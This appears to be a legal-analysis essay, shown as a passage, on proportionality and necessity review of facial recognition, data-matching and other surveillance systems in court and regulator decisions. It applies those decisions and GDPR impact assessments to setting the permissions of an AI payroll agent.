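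- They brought no claim under the public sector equality duty, which had helped Bridges to win. The judges said their barrister had "no more than faintly asserted" a risk of racial discrimination.
- They pointed out that some watchlists, which held between about 10,000 and 17,000 names, seemed to have served for more than one place. The judges accepted that this may have happened but said it concerned the use of the policy, which was outside the claim.

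*Live facial recognition*, an Inforrm article by the legal scholar William Page, concludes that the legality of the cameras still rests on an incomplete analysis because nobody asked the court whether their use was necessary.

The omission is striking because the policy contains its own proportionality test. Before each deployment, an authorising officer must be satisfied that the cameras are likely to achieve a policing objective, consider alternatives that would affect people's rights less, and strike a fair balance. If a less intrusive method could achieve the objective, the officer should refuse. Holgate and Farbey treated this procedure as an important safeguard against arbitrary use. But they saw a blank copy of the authorisation form. They could see that it contained the right questions, and the claim gave them no reason to examine how officers had answered.

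According to Local Government Lawyer's *High Court upholds Metropolitan Police live facial recognition policy*, Carlo said after the ruling that she and Thompson planned to appeal, and Big Brother Watch began raising money for it. Digital Journal's *London police to extend use of live facial recognition, drones* (2026) reported in June that the force was already expanding its use of the cameras, and quoted its commissioner arguing that policing would fail if it could not keep pace with criminals. SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026) reports that during a six-month pilot in Croydon, more than 470,000 people passed cameras mounted on street furniture such as lampposts, and the police made 173 arrests, or about one for every 2,700 people. These figures are good evidence of suitability. To judge necessity, a court would also need to know how many of those arrests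 the police could have made by other means.

### The cases that reached necessity or balancing

The EU's Court of Justice has used the necessity test to limit a passenger-screening system. An EU directive requires airlines to hand over passenger data, which national authorities compare with databases and with "pre-determined" criteria for spotting possible terrorists and serious criminals. The Ligue des droits humains, a Belgian human rights organisation, challenged the Belgian law implementing the directive. The court upheld the directive but interpreted it as allowing only what was strictly necessary. For example, a state could not screen all flights within the EU unless it faced a real terrorist threat, and it could not keep every passenger's data for five years.

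The court also held that the directive rules out self-learning systems that can change the criteria or their weights without human intervention or review. The first reason was that such criteria are no longer pre-determined. The second was that nobody may be able to work out why an opaque system flagged a passenger, which makes the result hard to challenge in court. Errors were common even without self-learning. In 2018 and 2019, human reviewers rejected at least five out of every six automated matches. The ruling interprets the wording of one directive and does not ban machine learning in general, but its second reason could apply to any system whose decisions people need to contest.

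Opacity was also decisive in the Dutch case. SyRI, short for System Risk Indication, combined data from several public bodies, including tax, benefit, housing and debt records, and reported people who seemed worth investigating for fraud. The court in The Hague accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate and important aim. It did not decide whether the legislation was clear enough to count as law, and ruled instead on whether the legislation struck a fair balance. The government would not disclose the risk model or the indicators it used, partly because people might then adapt their behaviour, and the law did not require it to tell people that SyRI had reported on them. The judges could not check whether the system was accurate or whether it discriminated against poorer neighbourhoods, where the authorities had used it. They held that the safeguards were too weak for the intrusion and set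 the legislation aside.

The burden of proof had a similar effect on Serco. A government may have good reasons for secrecy, but it cannot then ask a court to take the system's benefits on trust.

The German judgment is the most relevant to autonomy because it requires the law to limit how powerful the analysis can be. Police in Hesse used a platform built on software from the American company Palantir to link their databases and search them for connections. Hamburg had passed a similar law but had not yet used it. The Constitutional Court accepted that such analysis served a legitimate aim and was suitable and necessary, since it can find links that officers would miss. But both laws failed at the balancing stage because they let police analyse very large amounts of data by almost any method, to prevent certain crimes, before anyone had identified a specific danger.

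The court explained that the severity of the intrusion depends on the kind and amount of data and on the method of analysis. Looking up a known suspect is less intrusive than having software generate new suspicions or build profiles of people who were never suspects. If the law permits far-reaching analysis, police may use it only against an identifiable danger to especially important interests, such as life or liberty. If the law limits the data and methods, a lower threshold may be enough. Legislators can therefore fix a defective law by raising the threshold or narrowing the analysis. The court added that self-learning systems pose special risks, because their workings can become hard to review, and need their own procedural safeguards.

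In *Glukhin*, the European Court found that Russia's use of facial recognition against a lone demonstrator did not meet the threshold of a pressing social need. In 2019 Nikolay Glukhin rode the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of a jailed activist. The police found pictures of this online, identified him, apparently by facial recognition, and arrested him in the metro a few days later, seemingly with the help of live cameras. A Russian court fined him for failing to give notice of a one-man demonstration. He could not prove that the police had used the technology, but the European Court inferred it from the speed of the identification and the government's failure to deny it. The judges doubted that Russian law set adequate limits, but they based their decision on the lack of need. The offence was minor, he had endangered nobody, and the live use of facial recognition required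 the highest level of justification.

The technology was much the same as in Cardiff, where the Court of Appeal thought the effect on Bridges was negligible. But police in Cardiff discarded Bridges's data, while police in Moscow used Glukhin's to arrest him for a peaceful protest. A test for agents should likewise consider the action that follows from the analysis as well as the tool.

### Rules for an agent's discretion

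The two British cases suggest that, before giving any agent autonomy, the first step is to check whether anybody has written down what it may do, to whom and in which circumstances. Suppose the employer's policy says that the payroll agent may correct missing clock entries, duplicated shifts, and "other irregularities that need attention". The last item has the same defect as the watchlist category for people "where intelligence is required", because it leaves the decision to whoever applies the rule, in this case the agent.

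An AI agent adds a layer of discretion that the courts did not have to consider. In *Bridges*, the software followed a fixed procedure, and the judges worried about the officers who chose its targets. An employer's staff choose an agent's permissions, but the agent then makes further choices of its own. A written policy can bind the staff, who can read it and face discipline for ignoring it. An instruction to the agent is less secure, because the agent may misread it or follow a hidden instruction in someone's email. If the payroll system itself blocks deductions above £50, the limit holds whatever the agent decides. Limits built into permissions therefore serve the purpose of the legality requirement better than limits the agent is asked to respect.

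The Court of Justice's objection to self-learning systems also applies to some agents that do not learn after deployment. An agent's underlying model may stay fixed while the agent decides for each worker which facts matter and how much. In that case nobody has set its criteria in advance, so a worker who wants to contest a deduction faces much the same problem as the airline passenger.

The London case shows that clear rules are only a minimum. For example, the rule "The agent may change any employee's wages at any time" is clear, but it does not limit the agent's power over wages.

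### More powerful analysis, stronger justification

The German approach offers a way to set an agent's limits that is more flexible than a single level of autonomy. The deployer can decide what has to happen before the agent may use each permission, and ask for more as the analysis becomes more intrusive. For the payroll office, this might look as follows:

| What the agent may do | What must come first |
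|---|---|
| Compare a worker's clock entries with the rota | A gap in the record |
| Search that worker's emails for an explanation | A gap that the worker could not explain, and a significant sum at stake |
| Search all staff's emails and door records for patterns of fraud | Specific evidence of organised fraud, and a manager's decision |

The thresholds are illustrative, and an employer would have to defend each one. With such thresholds, the agent can have a powerful tool for rare emergencies without using it every day. A deployer that wants fewer restrictions can narrow the data or the method, just as German legislators can.

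### Human checks

The Court of Appeal did not consider human approval enough to meet South Wales Police's equality duty. Deployers often cite such approval in response to concerns about autonomy, and the force had required two people, at least one of them a police officer, to agree before anyone approached a member of the public. But it had never found out whether its software made more mistakes with women or ethnic minorities, and people also make mistakes when identifying strangers. The manufacturer's refusal to disclose its training data did not excuse the force, because the force could not delegate its duty. An officer had reviewed 290 alerts, 208 of them false, and saw no sign of bias, but he had no information about the people who passed the cameras without triggering an alert.

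The London figures give a rough idea of how well the human check works. According to Holgate and Farbey, the cameras produced 12 false alerts between January and early October 2025, and four of them led to no contact with the person. So officers caught at most a third of the errors before approaching someone. The numbers are tiny, and a quick conversation may have cleared up some of the other errors. Still, an employer that relies on a payroll clerk to catch wrong deductions should measure how many the clerk catches.

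### Where the comparison with state surveillance breaks down

The legality requirement binds public authorities. A police policy, for example, counts as law only if the public can read it. A private employer needs no statute before it lets an agent correct wages, and it usually has no duty to publish its internal policy. An employer could follow the same requirement voluntarily, or a regulator could impose it, but the judgments do not.

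The cases also concern surveillance, where the state burdens people mainly by collecting and analysing information. An agent may do this too, but it may also spend money, send messages or delete files. The courts rank intrusions on a scale from street photographs to DNA, and it is not obvious where a harm such as a wrongly docked wage would fall on it.

Another difficulty is whether to count everyone affected. If many negligible burdens never add up, an agent that skimmed the emails of 5,000 employees would impose no more burden, in law, than one that skimmed a single person's. But the Court of Appeal confined its view to one man's challenge to two particular deployments, and accepted that judges might properly count everyone affected by a general policy. Under the London police's policy, the more people a deployment affects, the less likely it is to be proportionate. A decision to deploy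 an agent is a general policy, so it makes sense to count everyone affected by it too.

The largest difference between court review and a deployment gate is timing. Apart from Hamburg's law, which the German court struck down before anyone had used it, these systems were already running when the judges ruled. South Wales Police had been scanning faces for three years. Courts in that position can examine past use but decline to rule on what might happen next. When the London claimants raised the prospect of permanent cameras, like those already installed in Croydon, Holgate and Farbey refused to consider the consequences because "that would involve speculation". Two months later the police announced fixed cameras for the West End and Soho. Reviewers at a gate have to decide at the stage the judges considered too early, so they need evidence from trial deployments and limits that the deployer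 cannot widen without another review.

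## How do courts and regulators decide whether a less intrusive means would have worked?

Regulators compare a measure with its alternatives far more often than the courts in the surveillance cases did. Under Alexy's formula, a measure m fails if some available alternative a achieves the aim at least as well, E(a) ≥ E(m), and burdens people less, B(a) < B(m). The parties mostly argue about the first condition, especially how closely an alternative such as a swipe card has to match the results of a fingerprint scanner. They rarely dispute the second, since a swipe card is clearly less intrusive.

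### Why strict equality lets almost everything pass

Suppose cards and spot checks would stop 97% of false clock entries, and fingerprints would stop 99%. On a literal reading of the necessity test, the fingerprint clock is necessary because cards and spot checks achieve less and so don't count as an alternative. If a camera above the clock would raise the figure to 99.5%, the camera is necessary too. An employer could keep adding surveillance for as long as each addition caught one more cheat. This reading excludes only measures that burden people for no extra benefit, and organisations seldom buy those. An AI agent that acts without approval would pass just as easily, because an approval step nearly always takes some time and so wouldn't count as an equally effective alternative.

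A demanding definition of the aim can also rule out less intrusive means. In *Alberta v. Hutterian Brethren of Wilson Colony* (2009), the Supreme Court of Canada considered a rule requiring a photograph on every driving licence. The province ran facial recognition software over the stored photographs to catch people applying under false names. Members of a Hutterite community, whose religion forbids being photographed, offered to carry licences without a photograph, marked as not valid for identification. About 250 Hutterites had held licences without photographs under an earlier exemption, while more than 700,000 Albertans had no licence and so were not in the database. The Hutterites lost by four votes to three. The majority accepted that an alternative need not achieve the aim exactly as well as the original rule, but they defined the aim as minimising the risk of identity theft and held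 that any exemption would compromise it.

The opposite extreme, counting any alternative that advances the aim a little, is no better, because the least intrusive option would then win however badly it worked. A paper sheet would be chosen over the card, and a request to be honest over the sheet.

### How much effectiveness may an alternative lose?

Alexy requires only that the two means be broadly equal in suitability. This amounts to adding a tolerance δ to the formula:

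E(a) ≥ E(m) − δ and B(a) < B(m).

With a tolerance of three percentage points, the cards work well enough that the fingerprint clock fails the necessity test. But someone has to choose the tolerance, δ, and a two-point loss that hardly matters for a payroll might be unacceptable for a bomb detector.

Aharon Barak, a former president of Israel's Supreme Court, keeps the strict version in his book *Proportionality* (2012). In his account, a measure remains necessary if the alternative works less well or costs more. The judge then considers the alternative again at the balancing step, asking whether the measure's extra gain over it, E(m) − E(a), justifies the extra burden, B(m) − B(a). Barak's court reasoned this way in *Beit Sourik* (2004), a case about the route of the separation barrier in the West Bank. The judges accepted the army's view that its route was safer than one proposed by a group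 of former officers, so the route passed the necessity step. But they rejected most of the sections under review because the added security was small compared with the added harm to villagers whom the barrier would cut off from their farmland.

The same comparison works for the clock. If false entries cost a company with 200 workers €100,000 a year, the two extra percentage points are worth €2,000 a year, or €10 per worker. An employer would find it hard to justify taking someone's fingerprints for that amount.

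David Bilchitz, a South African legal scholar, proposes a "moderate" necessity test in *Necessity and Proportionality* (2014). The reviewer lists realistic alternatives, asks whether each would achieve the aim in a real and substantial way, and assesses how each affects the right. The reviewer then compares them, and may prefer an alternative that is slightly less effective but burdens the right much less. This brings some balancing into the necessity step, which is opposed by those who want to keep the two separate.

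The European Court of Human Rights has no settled standard for deciding whether a less restrictive means would have worked. In *'Don't Use a Sledgehammer to Crack a Nut'* (2015), Eva Brems and Laurens Lavrysen found that the court looks for less restrictive means only in some cases, and often treats a milder option as one factor in an overall judgement. They favour making the comparison more consistently. In *Animal Defenders International v. United Kingdom* (2013), which concerned a ban on political advertising on television, the court held that whether the legislature could have chosen a less restrictive rule was not the central question about such a general law.

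Barak's approach makes the reviewer state how much the more intrusive measure adds, whereas a tolerance can hide that judgement in the choice of δ. But it depends on judges being willing to reject a measure at the last step, balancing. In Canada, balancing has rarely decided a case alone, and a measure that passes the necessity test has usually been upheld, so a strict reading does more harm there.

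### Farm subsidies, identity cards and "Monsieur or Madame"

The EU's Court of Justice says that limits on data protection must be strictly necessary, but it has not always required a less intrusive alternative to be equally effective. *Schecke* (2010) concerned EU rules that made member states publish, on a searchable public website, the name, municipality and subsidy of everyone who received certain farm payments. The court accepted that taxpayers have an interest in knowing where the money goes. It struck the rules down for individuals because nothing showed that the EU institutions had considered publishing less, for example by taking account of how much people received, how often and for how long. The court did not require proof that publishing less would have informed the public equally well.

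The court was stricter with the alternative in Case C-61/22 (2024), about a regulation that requires two fingerprints in the chip of EU identity cards. A photograph alone would be less intrusive, but the judges held that it would also be less effective, because ageing, illness, surgery and a change in lifestyle can alter a face. They also rejected storing only selected points from each print, since complete images make it easier for one country to read another's cards. They gave no figures for how many more forgeries or false identities the fingerprints would expose. The court found the regulation invalid for an unrelated reason, the wrong legislative procedure, but left it in force until the end of 2026 at the latest so that legislators could adopt it again.

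In *Mousse* (2025), the alternative met even the strict formula. The French railway's ticketing company required online customers to choose "Monsieur" or "Madame", and Mousse, an anti-discrimination association, objected. The court answered that the company could greet everyone with a polite, gender-neutral phrase and the ticket would be just as valid. The women-only carriages on some night trains were a reason to ask only the people booking those trains.

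The reasons for rejecting the milder option help reconcile the three outcomes. The institutions in *Schecke* had no reasons on record, and the railway's reasons covered only some of its passengers. In the identity card case, the court accepted, without measurements, a plausible reason that applied to everybody. That is a fairly low standard of proof for a measure that affects most adults in the EU.

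### Regulators and the nearest alternative

Serco claimed that only biometrics could *eliminate* clocking in for absent colleagues. That claim would have succeeded under a strict comparison, because no card can eliminate the practice, but the ICO did not accept elimination as the standard.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, used a more exact method in its Opinion 11/2024 on facial recognition at airports. It compared designs that had the same aim and technology but stored the face data differently. In each design, passengers volunteer to have a camera recognise them at checkpoints so that they get through faster. The system compares their face with a stored template of measurements taken when they enrolled.

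| Where the template is | Who controls access | The EDPB's view |
|---|---|---|
| On the passenger's own device | The passenger | Can comply with the GDPR, given safeguards |
| In an encrypted database at the airport | The passenger, who alone holds the key | Can comply with the GDPR, given safeguards |
| In a central database at the airport | The airport operator | Does not comply |
| In the cloud | The airline or its supplier | Does not comply |

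The EDPB reasoned that the first two designs could improve passenger flow as much as the last two, and that a breach of a central database could expose many people at once. It did not measure queue times, but the comparison is still persuasive because where a template is stored has no obvious effect on how fast someone walks through a gate. For a system with adjustable settings, the best alternative to examine is often the same system with one setting changed.

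Canada's federal privacy commissioner asks four questions about an intrusive measure: whether it is necessary to meet a specific need, whether it is likely to be effective, whether the loss of privacy is proportionate to the benefit, and whether a less invasive measure could achieve the same end. The Federal Court adopted these questions in *Eastmond v. Canadian Pacific Railway* (2004), a case about cameras the company had installed at a Toronto rail yard to deter theft, vandalism and trespassing. The commissioner had ruled against the cameras, partly because the company had not properly assessed milder measures such as better lighting.

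The judge answered the same four questions in the company's favour. The company had considered fencing the yard and hiring guards, and the judge accepted that both would cost too much and disrupt its work. Staff viewed the recordings only after an incident, and otherwise erased them within 96 hours. The case shows that an alternative's effectiveness also depends on the budget, since enough guards could probably protect any rail yard, but a company doesn't have to spend without limit to avoid using a camera. Deciding how much more it should spend requires balancing, although the issue usually comes up as whether the alternative is "available".

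### Bunnings: one system, two answers

The Australian hardware chain Bunnings used facial recognition in more than 60 of its warehouse-sized stores between November 2018 and November 2021. Cameras captured the face of everyone who came in, and software compared it with a database of people whom Bunnings associated with violence, threats, serious theft, refund fraud or organised crime. The database held a few hundred people, according to Pinsent Masons' *Australian tribunal decision helps shape how businesses use facial recognition technology*. If the software found a match, an employee compared the pictures before anyone acted. If it found no match, it deleted the data after an average of 4.17 milliseconds.

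Australian law normally requires consent for collecting biometric data. An exception applies if an organisation has reason to suspect unlawful activity and "reasonably believes" that it needs the data to take appropriate action. In October 2024, Australia's Privacy Commissioner, Carly Kind, decided that Bunnings did not qualify for the exception. The Administrative Review Tribunal considered the matter afresh and reached the opposite conclusion on 4 February 2026. Both examined whether the system was suitable, what the alternatives were, and whether the benefits were proportionate to the loss of privacy.

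| | Privacy Commissioner | Tribunal |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Dealing with crime in the stores generally | Dealing with known repeat offenders |
| Alternatives | Less intrusive ways to reduce crime | Other controls that could pick out a repeat offender |
| Evidence stressed | Most threats came from people the system could not recognise | Repeat offenders did much of the harm, and the system found them |
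| Legal question | Was the collection necessary? | Could Bunnings reasonably believe that it was? |

The Commissioner and the Tribunal probably reached opposite results mainly because they defined the aim differently. *Proceed with caution! Privacy lessons from Bunnings & Privacy Commissioner*, an analysis by the law firm KWM, reports that the Commissioner wanted the aim to include first-time offenders, whom the system could not identify. The Tribunal accepted Bunnings's narrower aim.

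The way the aim is defined can change the answer, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a store has 100 incidents a month, and people in its facial recognition database commit 20 of them. Facial recognition prevents 10 of those 20 and nothing else. Extra guards prevent 15 of the 100, including 3 by people in the database. If the aim is to reduce crime, the guards do better, by 15 to 10, without scanning anyone's face. If the aim is to stop repeat offenders, facial recognition does better, by 10 to 3, so the guards are not an equally effective alternative.

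Bunnings had a real reason to focus on repeat offenders. Information Age's *Bunnings gets go ahead for facial surveillance* reports the company's calculation that the top 10% of offenders caused at least 66% of its losses from theft. But an aim can be defined so narrowly that it includes the method. Kind dealt with this problem in a later case, *Commissioner Initiated Investigation into Kmart Australia Limited (Privacy)* (2025). Kmart, a department store chain, had used facial recognition against refund fraud in 28 stores. It described the action it needed to take as including a check on whether the customer was in its database of suspects. Kind called this circular, since a particular method of investigation will nearly always need the data it runs on. She redefined the action as detecting and preventing fraudulent returns.

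In Bunnings, likewise, protecting staff from people who have attacked them before is an aim, and recognising those people as they walk in is a means of achieving it. A guard at the entrance might serve the aim to some extent, but only facial recognition can identify those people well across dozens of stores. According to KWM's summary, the Tribunal found that no other security control could identify repeat offenders in the way facial recognition could. This suggests the Tribunal judged the alternatives at least partly by whether they could recognise repeat offenders, rather than only by whether they could protect staff.

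The Tribunal's other reasons for rejecting the alternatives are stronger. It considered less invasive measures that Bunnings had already used, so it could draw on experience as well as a list of possibilities. The law firm Holding Redlich's article *Learnings from the Bunnings FRT appeal* (2026) lists the features that the Tribunal thought set these stores apart: their size, their several entrances and exits, some of them for cars, and their shelves of axes, screwdrivers and drills that anyone can use as weapons. A guard at one door is less useful in such a building. Still, continuing crime in stores with guards shows only that the existing guards were not enough, not what more guards or better-placed ones would have achieved.

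The evidence had a similar gap, because none of it measured how facial recognition compares with spending the same money on something else. A store manager in the Melbourne suburb of Broadmeadows estimated that a violent, threatening or aggressive incident happened about once a day. The system generated a significant number of matches, and Gadens' *Facial recognition technology on trial* reports that the Tribunal took account of evidence that Bunnings had significantly reduced theft. But the company's own security manager conceded that people outside the database committed the "vast majority" of incidents, and that a face mask defeated the system. Kind relied on the same weaknesses in *Facial recognition technology in retail settings after the Bunnings decision*. The high number of matches shows that the software recognises people, and the store manager's account shows that the problem is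 serious, but E(a) remains unknown.

When the evidence is this thin, the legal standard can decide the case. The Commissioner argued to the Tribunal that "necessary" means essential. The Tribunal preferred a definition from her office's guidelines, under which a necessary measure must be more than helpful or convenient but need not be indispensable. The Commissioner had used that definition herself in the Kmart case, so this disagreement probably mattered less than the words "reasonably believes". Gilbert + Tobin's *Administrative Review Tribunal upholds Bunnings' use of facial recognition technology* explains that the Commissioner had applied the three factors to necessity itself, while the Tribunal applied them to Bunnings's belief. The Tribunal had to decide only whether Bunnings's view was reasonably open to it, not whose view was more persuasive.

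An alternative therefore rules out the measure only if no reasonable retailer could think the alternative inferior. That leaves much, but not all, of the decision to the company. In the Kmart case, Kind accepted that the manager responsible genuinely believed the system was necessary, and that a belief can be reasonable without proof that the system works. But the system could detect only some kinds of refund fraud, and Kmart had no evidence that anyone had considered its practical limits in detecting even those. She found that the exception did not apply.

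The two decision-makers also measured the burden differently. In the OAIC statement *Bunnings breached Australians' privacy with facial recognition tool*, Kind called facial recognition "the most intrusive option" because it affected everyone who entered. The system had probably scanned hundreds of thousands of people without their knowledge. The Tribunal agreed that the intrusion was significant and that storing someone's data for even a few milliseconds counts as collecting it. But it gave Bunnings credit for deleting the data quickly, which left little for a hacker to steal. Both points are correct, but they concern different harms. Quick deletion reduces the risk of a leak or later misuse, but it doesn't help a customer whom the system wrongly matches with a violent offender.

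The Tribunal found it reasonable for Bunnings to believe it had no alternatives, even though it held that Bunnings had broken other privacy rules by not carrying out a formal, documented risk assessment and not telling customers clearly about the system. This reasoning is hard to reconcile with *Schecke*. Bunnings did have evidence of how it had assessed other solutions, which Gilbert + Tobin describe as a key part of the case. The Tribunal thus let a company show afterwards, partly through witnesses, that it had compared its options. A gate could not work that way, because the reviewer needs the comparison before the company installs the cameras.

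Privacy Commissioner Kind did not appeal the Bunnings ruling. In OAIC's *Privacy Commissioner statement on Administrative Review Tribunal's Bunnings decision*, she told retailers to treat it as a case study rather than "a green light". Monash University, where critics of the ruling work, published an article with a more pessimistic title, *Bunnings decision may open door to facial recognition surveillance free-for-all*. The Tribunal will hear Kmart's case in early 2027, according to OAIC's *Privacy Commissioner publishes updated guidance on facial recognition in retail spaces*. Kmart's main aim was to stop refund fraud, so the Tribunal may have to say how far its reasoning in the Bunnings case depended on the violence there.

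### New Zealand measures the effect

Foodstuffs North Island, a New Zealand supermarket company, wanted to use facial recognition against violent and abusive customers. Before a wider rollout, the country's privacy regulator asked it to show that the technology was an effective and justified way to reduce crime (Warner, *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*). The company ran a trial in 25 supermarkets from February to September 2024. An independent evaluator compared these stores with others that did not have the system, and the regulator ran its own inquiry at the same time.

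The system scanned faces more than 225.9 million times, including repeat scans of the same shoppers, according to Biometric Update's *New Zealand's privacy watchdog okays Foodstuffs facial recognition trial*. It produced 1,742 alerts, about one for every 130,000 scans, and staff confirmed 1,208 of them. The evaluator estimated that the system reduced serious harmful behaviour by about 16%.

Foodstuffs also limited the burden. Staff could put people on a watchlist only for seriously harmful behaviour, could not add anyone under 18, and could not share the list with other stores. Two trained employees had to check each alert. RNZ (2025) reports that the company could not use the images as training data. During the trial, Foodstuffs raised the match score needed to trigger an alert from 90% to 92.5% to reduce mistakes.

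The Office of the Privacy Commissioner's *Inquiry into Foodstuffs North Island trial use of facial recognition technology*, published in June 2025, concluded that the trial complied with the Privacy Act despite a high level of intrusion. The regulator's announcement, *Supermarket trial of FRT inquiry results announced*, describes the system as effective, especially against serious violence.

This is much better evidence than Bunnings had. The comparison group helps to separate the effect of the cameras from a general rise or fall in crime, and the 16% reduction is a figure to weigh against the intrusion. But the trial compared facial recognition with the security that supermarkets already had. No group of stores spent the same money on guards, entrance gates or staff training instead. In the notation above, the evaluator estimated E(m) − E(0), where 0 stands for changing nothing, while the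 necessity step needs E(m) − E(a). The trial is therefore strong evidence of suitability but only indirect evidence of necessity.

Other features make even the 16% uncertain. Twenty-five stores is a small sample for rare events such as assaults. Employees watching for offenders may record incidents they would once have ignored, which would hide part of any improvement. The stores also put up signs about the cameras, and the signs alone may have deterred some people. The Australian tribunal thought notices could have this effect when it rejected Bunnings's argument for not disclosing its system.

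Civil liberties campaigners complained mainly about accuracy. In *Serious accuracy issues identified in Foodstuffs facial recognition trial*, a guest post for the New Zealand Council for Civil Liberties, Sagen argues that the inquiry's own report reveals serious problems. During the trial, staff at a Rotorua supermarket wrongly identified a Māori woman as a thief whom the store had banned. The regulator left open questions about bias and the effect on Māori and Pacific people. An average reduction in harm across all stores is little help in judging whether the mistakes fall mostly on one group.

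### Is it enough to think of an alternative?

A common criticism of necessity review is that the reviewer only has to imagine a milder option. In a 1979 US Supreme Court case, Justice Harry Blackmun remarked that only an unimaginative judge would fail to find a slightly less restrictive option in almost any situation. The same criticism can be made of the ICO, which named cards, fobs and sign-in sheets as alternatives at a leisure centre without testing them, and of the EU's Court of Justice, which struck down the subsidy rules because it could envisage other options. An organisation that has dealt with theft or fraud for years may reasonably resent losing because of alternatives that the reviewer has not tested.

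The case for making the organisation prove that a milder option would not work is that it has the information. Serco knew how many of its staff had cheated, or could have found out, while the ICO had no way to run a trial of swipe cards in Serco's buildings. If the regulator had to prove that the milder option would work, an organisation could protect any measure by never trying anything else. The organisation can also argue against an alternative that has been suggested. The Canadian railway did so by citing the cost of fences and guards, and Bunnings by citing its experience of other security measures, and both succeeded.

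The criticism is justified when a regulator ignores such answers or names an option too vague to test, such as "better training". A reviewer should therefore have to name a specific alternative that the organisation could obtain, and give some reason to expect it to work, such as its use by a similar business. The organisation would then have to show how far the alternative falls short.

How much evidence an organisation needs should depend on how intrusive its system is. A trial with comparison stores would be excessive for a swipe card, and too expensive for a corner shop. Warner notes that even after the Foodstuffs inquiry, the New Zealand regulator does not expect every organisation to run a trial in the same way. A large chain that plans to scan millions of faces has less excuse for not running a trial with comparison stores. It will usually install the system in some stores before others,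 and it could try the strongest alternative in a third group for little extra money.

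## What must a data protection impact assessment show, and how good are the ones that get written?

In the EU and Britain, a controller that plans something as intrusive as the New Zealand supermarkets' cameras must first justify it in a written data protection impact assessment (DPIA), even if no regulator asks. That makes the DPIA the closest thing in general data protection law to a gate on deploying AI agents.

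### When a DPIA is due and what it contains

As Rijo (2026), in *DPIA*, explains, three kinds of processing always require a DPIA under Article 35 of the GDPR:

- extensive automated evaluation of people, including profiling, that leads to decisions with legal or similarly serious effects
- large-scale use of criminal records or of sensitive data, such as health or biometric data
- large-scale, systematic monitoring of places open to the public

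In other cases the controller has to judge for itself whether the processing is likely to put people's rights and freedoms at high risk. EU regulators have published nine warning signs, and processing that shows two of them will usually need a DPIA. The payroll agent shows at least two. It uses new technology, and it handles data about employees, whom the regulators count as vulnerable because they can't easily refuse their employer. If it docks wages without a clerk's approval, it probably shows a third sign, automated decisions with significant effects.

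The GDPR prescribes no format, but every DPIA needs at least four things:

1. a systematic description of the processing and its purposes
2. an assessment of whether the processing is necessary and proportionate to those purposes
3. an assessment of the risks to the people concerned
4. the measures planned to deal with those risks

The second item is the proportionality test. A company that analyses every risk and lists fifty safeguards still hasn't met Article 35 if it never explains why it needs the processing.

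Many controllers have a data protection officer (DPO), who advises them on the law and monitors their compliance. They must ask for the DPO's advice on a DPIA, and they should seek the views of the people affected "where appropriate". Neither the DPO nor those people can veto the project. The controller must also review the assessment at least whenever the risk changes, so an employer would probably have to review its DPIA before removing an approval step from its payroll agent.

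### When the authority gets involved

Under the 1995 directive that the GDPR replaced, organisations had to notify regulators of most processing, and regulators checked the risky kinds in advance. The GDPR leaves most of these decisions to the controller, but Article 36 requires the controller to consult the data protection authority before it starts if a high risk remains after it has planned its safeguards. The authority then has eight weeks to give written advice, or fourteen in complex cases, and it can use its ordinary powers, which include banning the processing. A controller that skips a required DPIA or consultation risks a fine of up to €10 million or 2% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

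Rijo's description of the DPIA as "a gate, not a formality" is fair to the law, but the controller decides for itself whether the remaining risk is high. If it rates the risk "medium", it avoids a consultation with the data protection authority that can take up to fourteen weeks. An authority can disagree later. FC Barcelona rated 14 of 17 risks low and still received a fine under Article 35.

The duty to consult the authority also depends only on risk. Suppose the payroll agent seldom makes mistakes and the employer can easily reverse them, but the same agent with an approval step would achieve the employer's aim just as well. The unsupervised agent then fails the necessity test, but Article 36 does not require the employer to consult the authority, because the remaining risk is low.

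### The EDPB's template

In March 2026 the EDPB adopted a common form for DPIAs and opened it for consultation. Organisations do not have to use it, according to the EDPB's *Enhancing compliance and consistency*, and may assess risk by whatever method they prefer. The EDPB's *Template [2026] for Data Protection Impact Assessment (‘DPIA’)* (2026) covers the minimum that authorities want to see on record. For the payroll agent, the employer would fill it in roughly as follows:

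| Part of the form | What the controller records | Payroll agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | Who is responsible, which data, for what purposes, and how the data flow | Clock records, wage ledger, any emails the agent opens, the agent's supplier |
| 2 | Legal basis, reasons for using each item of data, safeguards | Why the agent needs the emails, whether an approval step is in place |
| 3 | Harms that arise by design, necessity, proportionality | Reading of private messages, comparison with a less autonomous agent |
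| 4 | Harms from failure, and the level of every risk before and after extra safeguards | A hijacked agent, a wage file sent to the wrong person |
| 5 | The DPO's advice and the views of the people affected | Views of clerks and of the workforce |
| 6 | The decision | Abandon, consult, proceed, or proceed on conditions |

The controller marks each safeguard in Part 2 as planned, partially implemented or implemented. The EDPB's *Template [2026] for Data Protection Impact Assessment (‘DPIA’) Explainer* (2026) reserves "implemented" for measures that operate in the live environment, "not just on paper", and have evidence that they work as intended.

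### Harm by design and harm by failure

Part 3 is for harms that can occur even if everything works as designed and everyone follows the rules. Malfunctions, mistakes, attacks and abuse by staff go in Part 4. If the employer gives its agent access to an inbox and the agent reads a message about a worker's sick child, that belongs in Part 3, but it would belong in Part 4 if a hacker had taken over the agent. The two parts roughly match the certain intrusion C and the possible harms pᵢ × hᵢ in the formula for an agent's burden, although a harm in Part 3 does not have to be certain.

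It is less clear how to classify an AI agent's ordinary mistakes. Suppose a trial shows that the agent gets 1% of wages wrong. Each wrong deduction looks like a malfunction, but the employer knows the error rate and has accepted it, so the mistakes are also a predictable result of the design.

The choice between Part 3 and Part 4 matters because the EDPB tells controllers to use the harms from Part 3 when they weigh the benefits of the processing against its disadvantages. The controller considers harms from failure only afterwards, when it rates all the risks and decides which are acceptable, and the EDPB doesn't tell it to go back and compare those harms with the benefits. An employer that put wrong deductions in Part 4 could therefore weigh the hours it saves against the loss of privacy but not the lost wages. A deployer should put any error rate it can predict in Part 3.

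In Part 4, controllers usually rate each risk by multiplying its likelihood by its severity, on scales of two to five levels. They do this once for the processing as planned and again after adding further safeguards. The EDPB warns that severity alone can make a risk unacceptable. This warning is useful for an agent that could delete the whole wage ledger, because multiplying by a low enough likelihood can make almost any harm look tolerable.

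### One box for necessity

To assess necessity, controllers must evaluate whether the processing is effective and the least intrusive option, and provide evidence. The EDPB's example is evidence of the alternatives they considered and how well each would achieve the purpose. The Belgian company with the fingerprint clock could not produce any such evidence.

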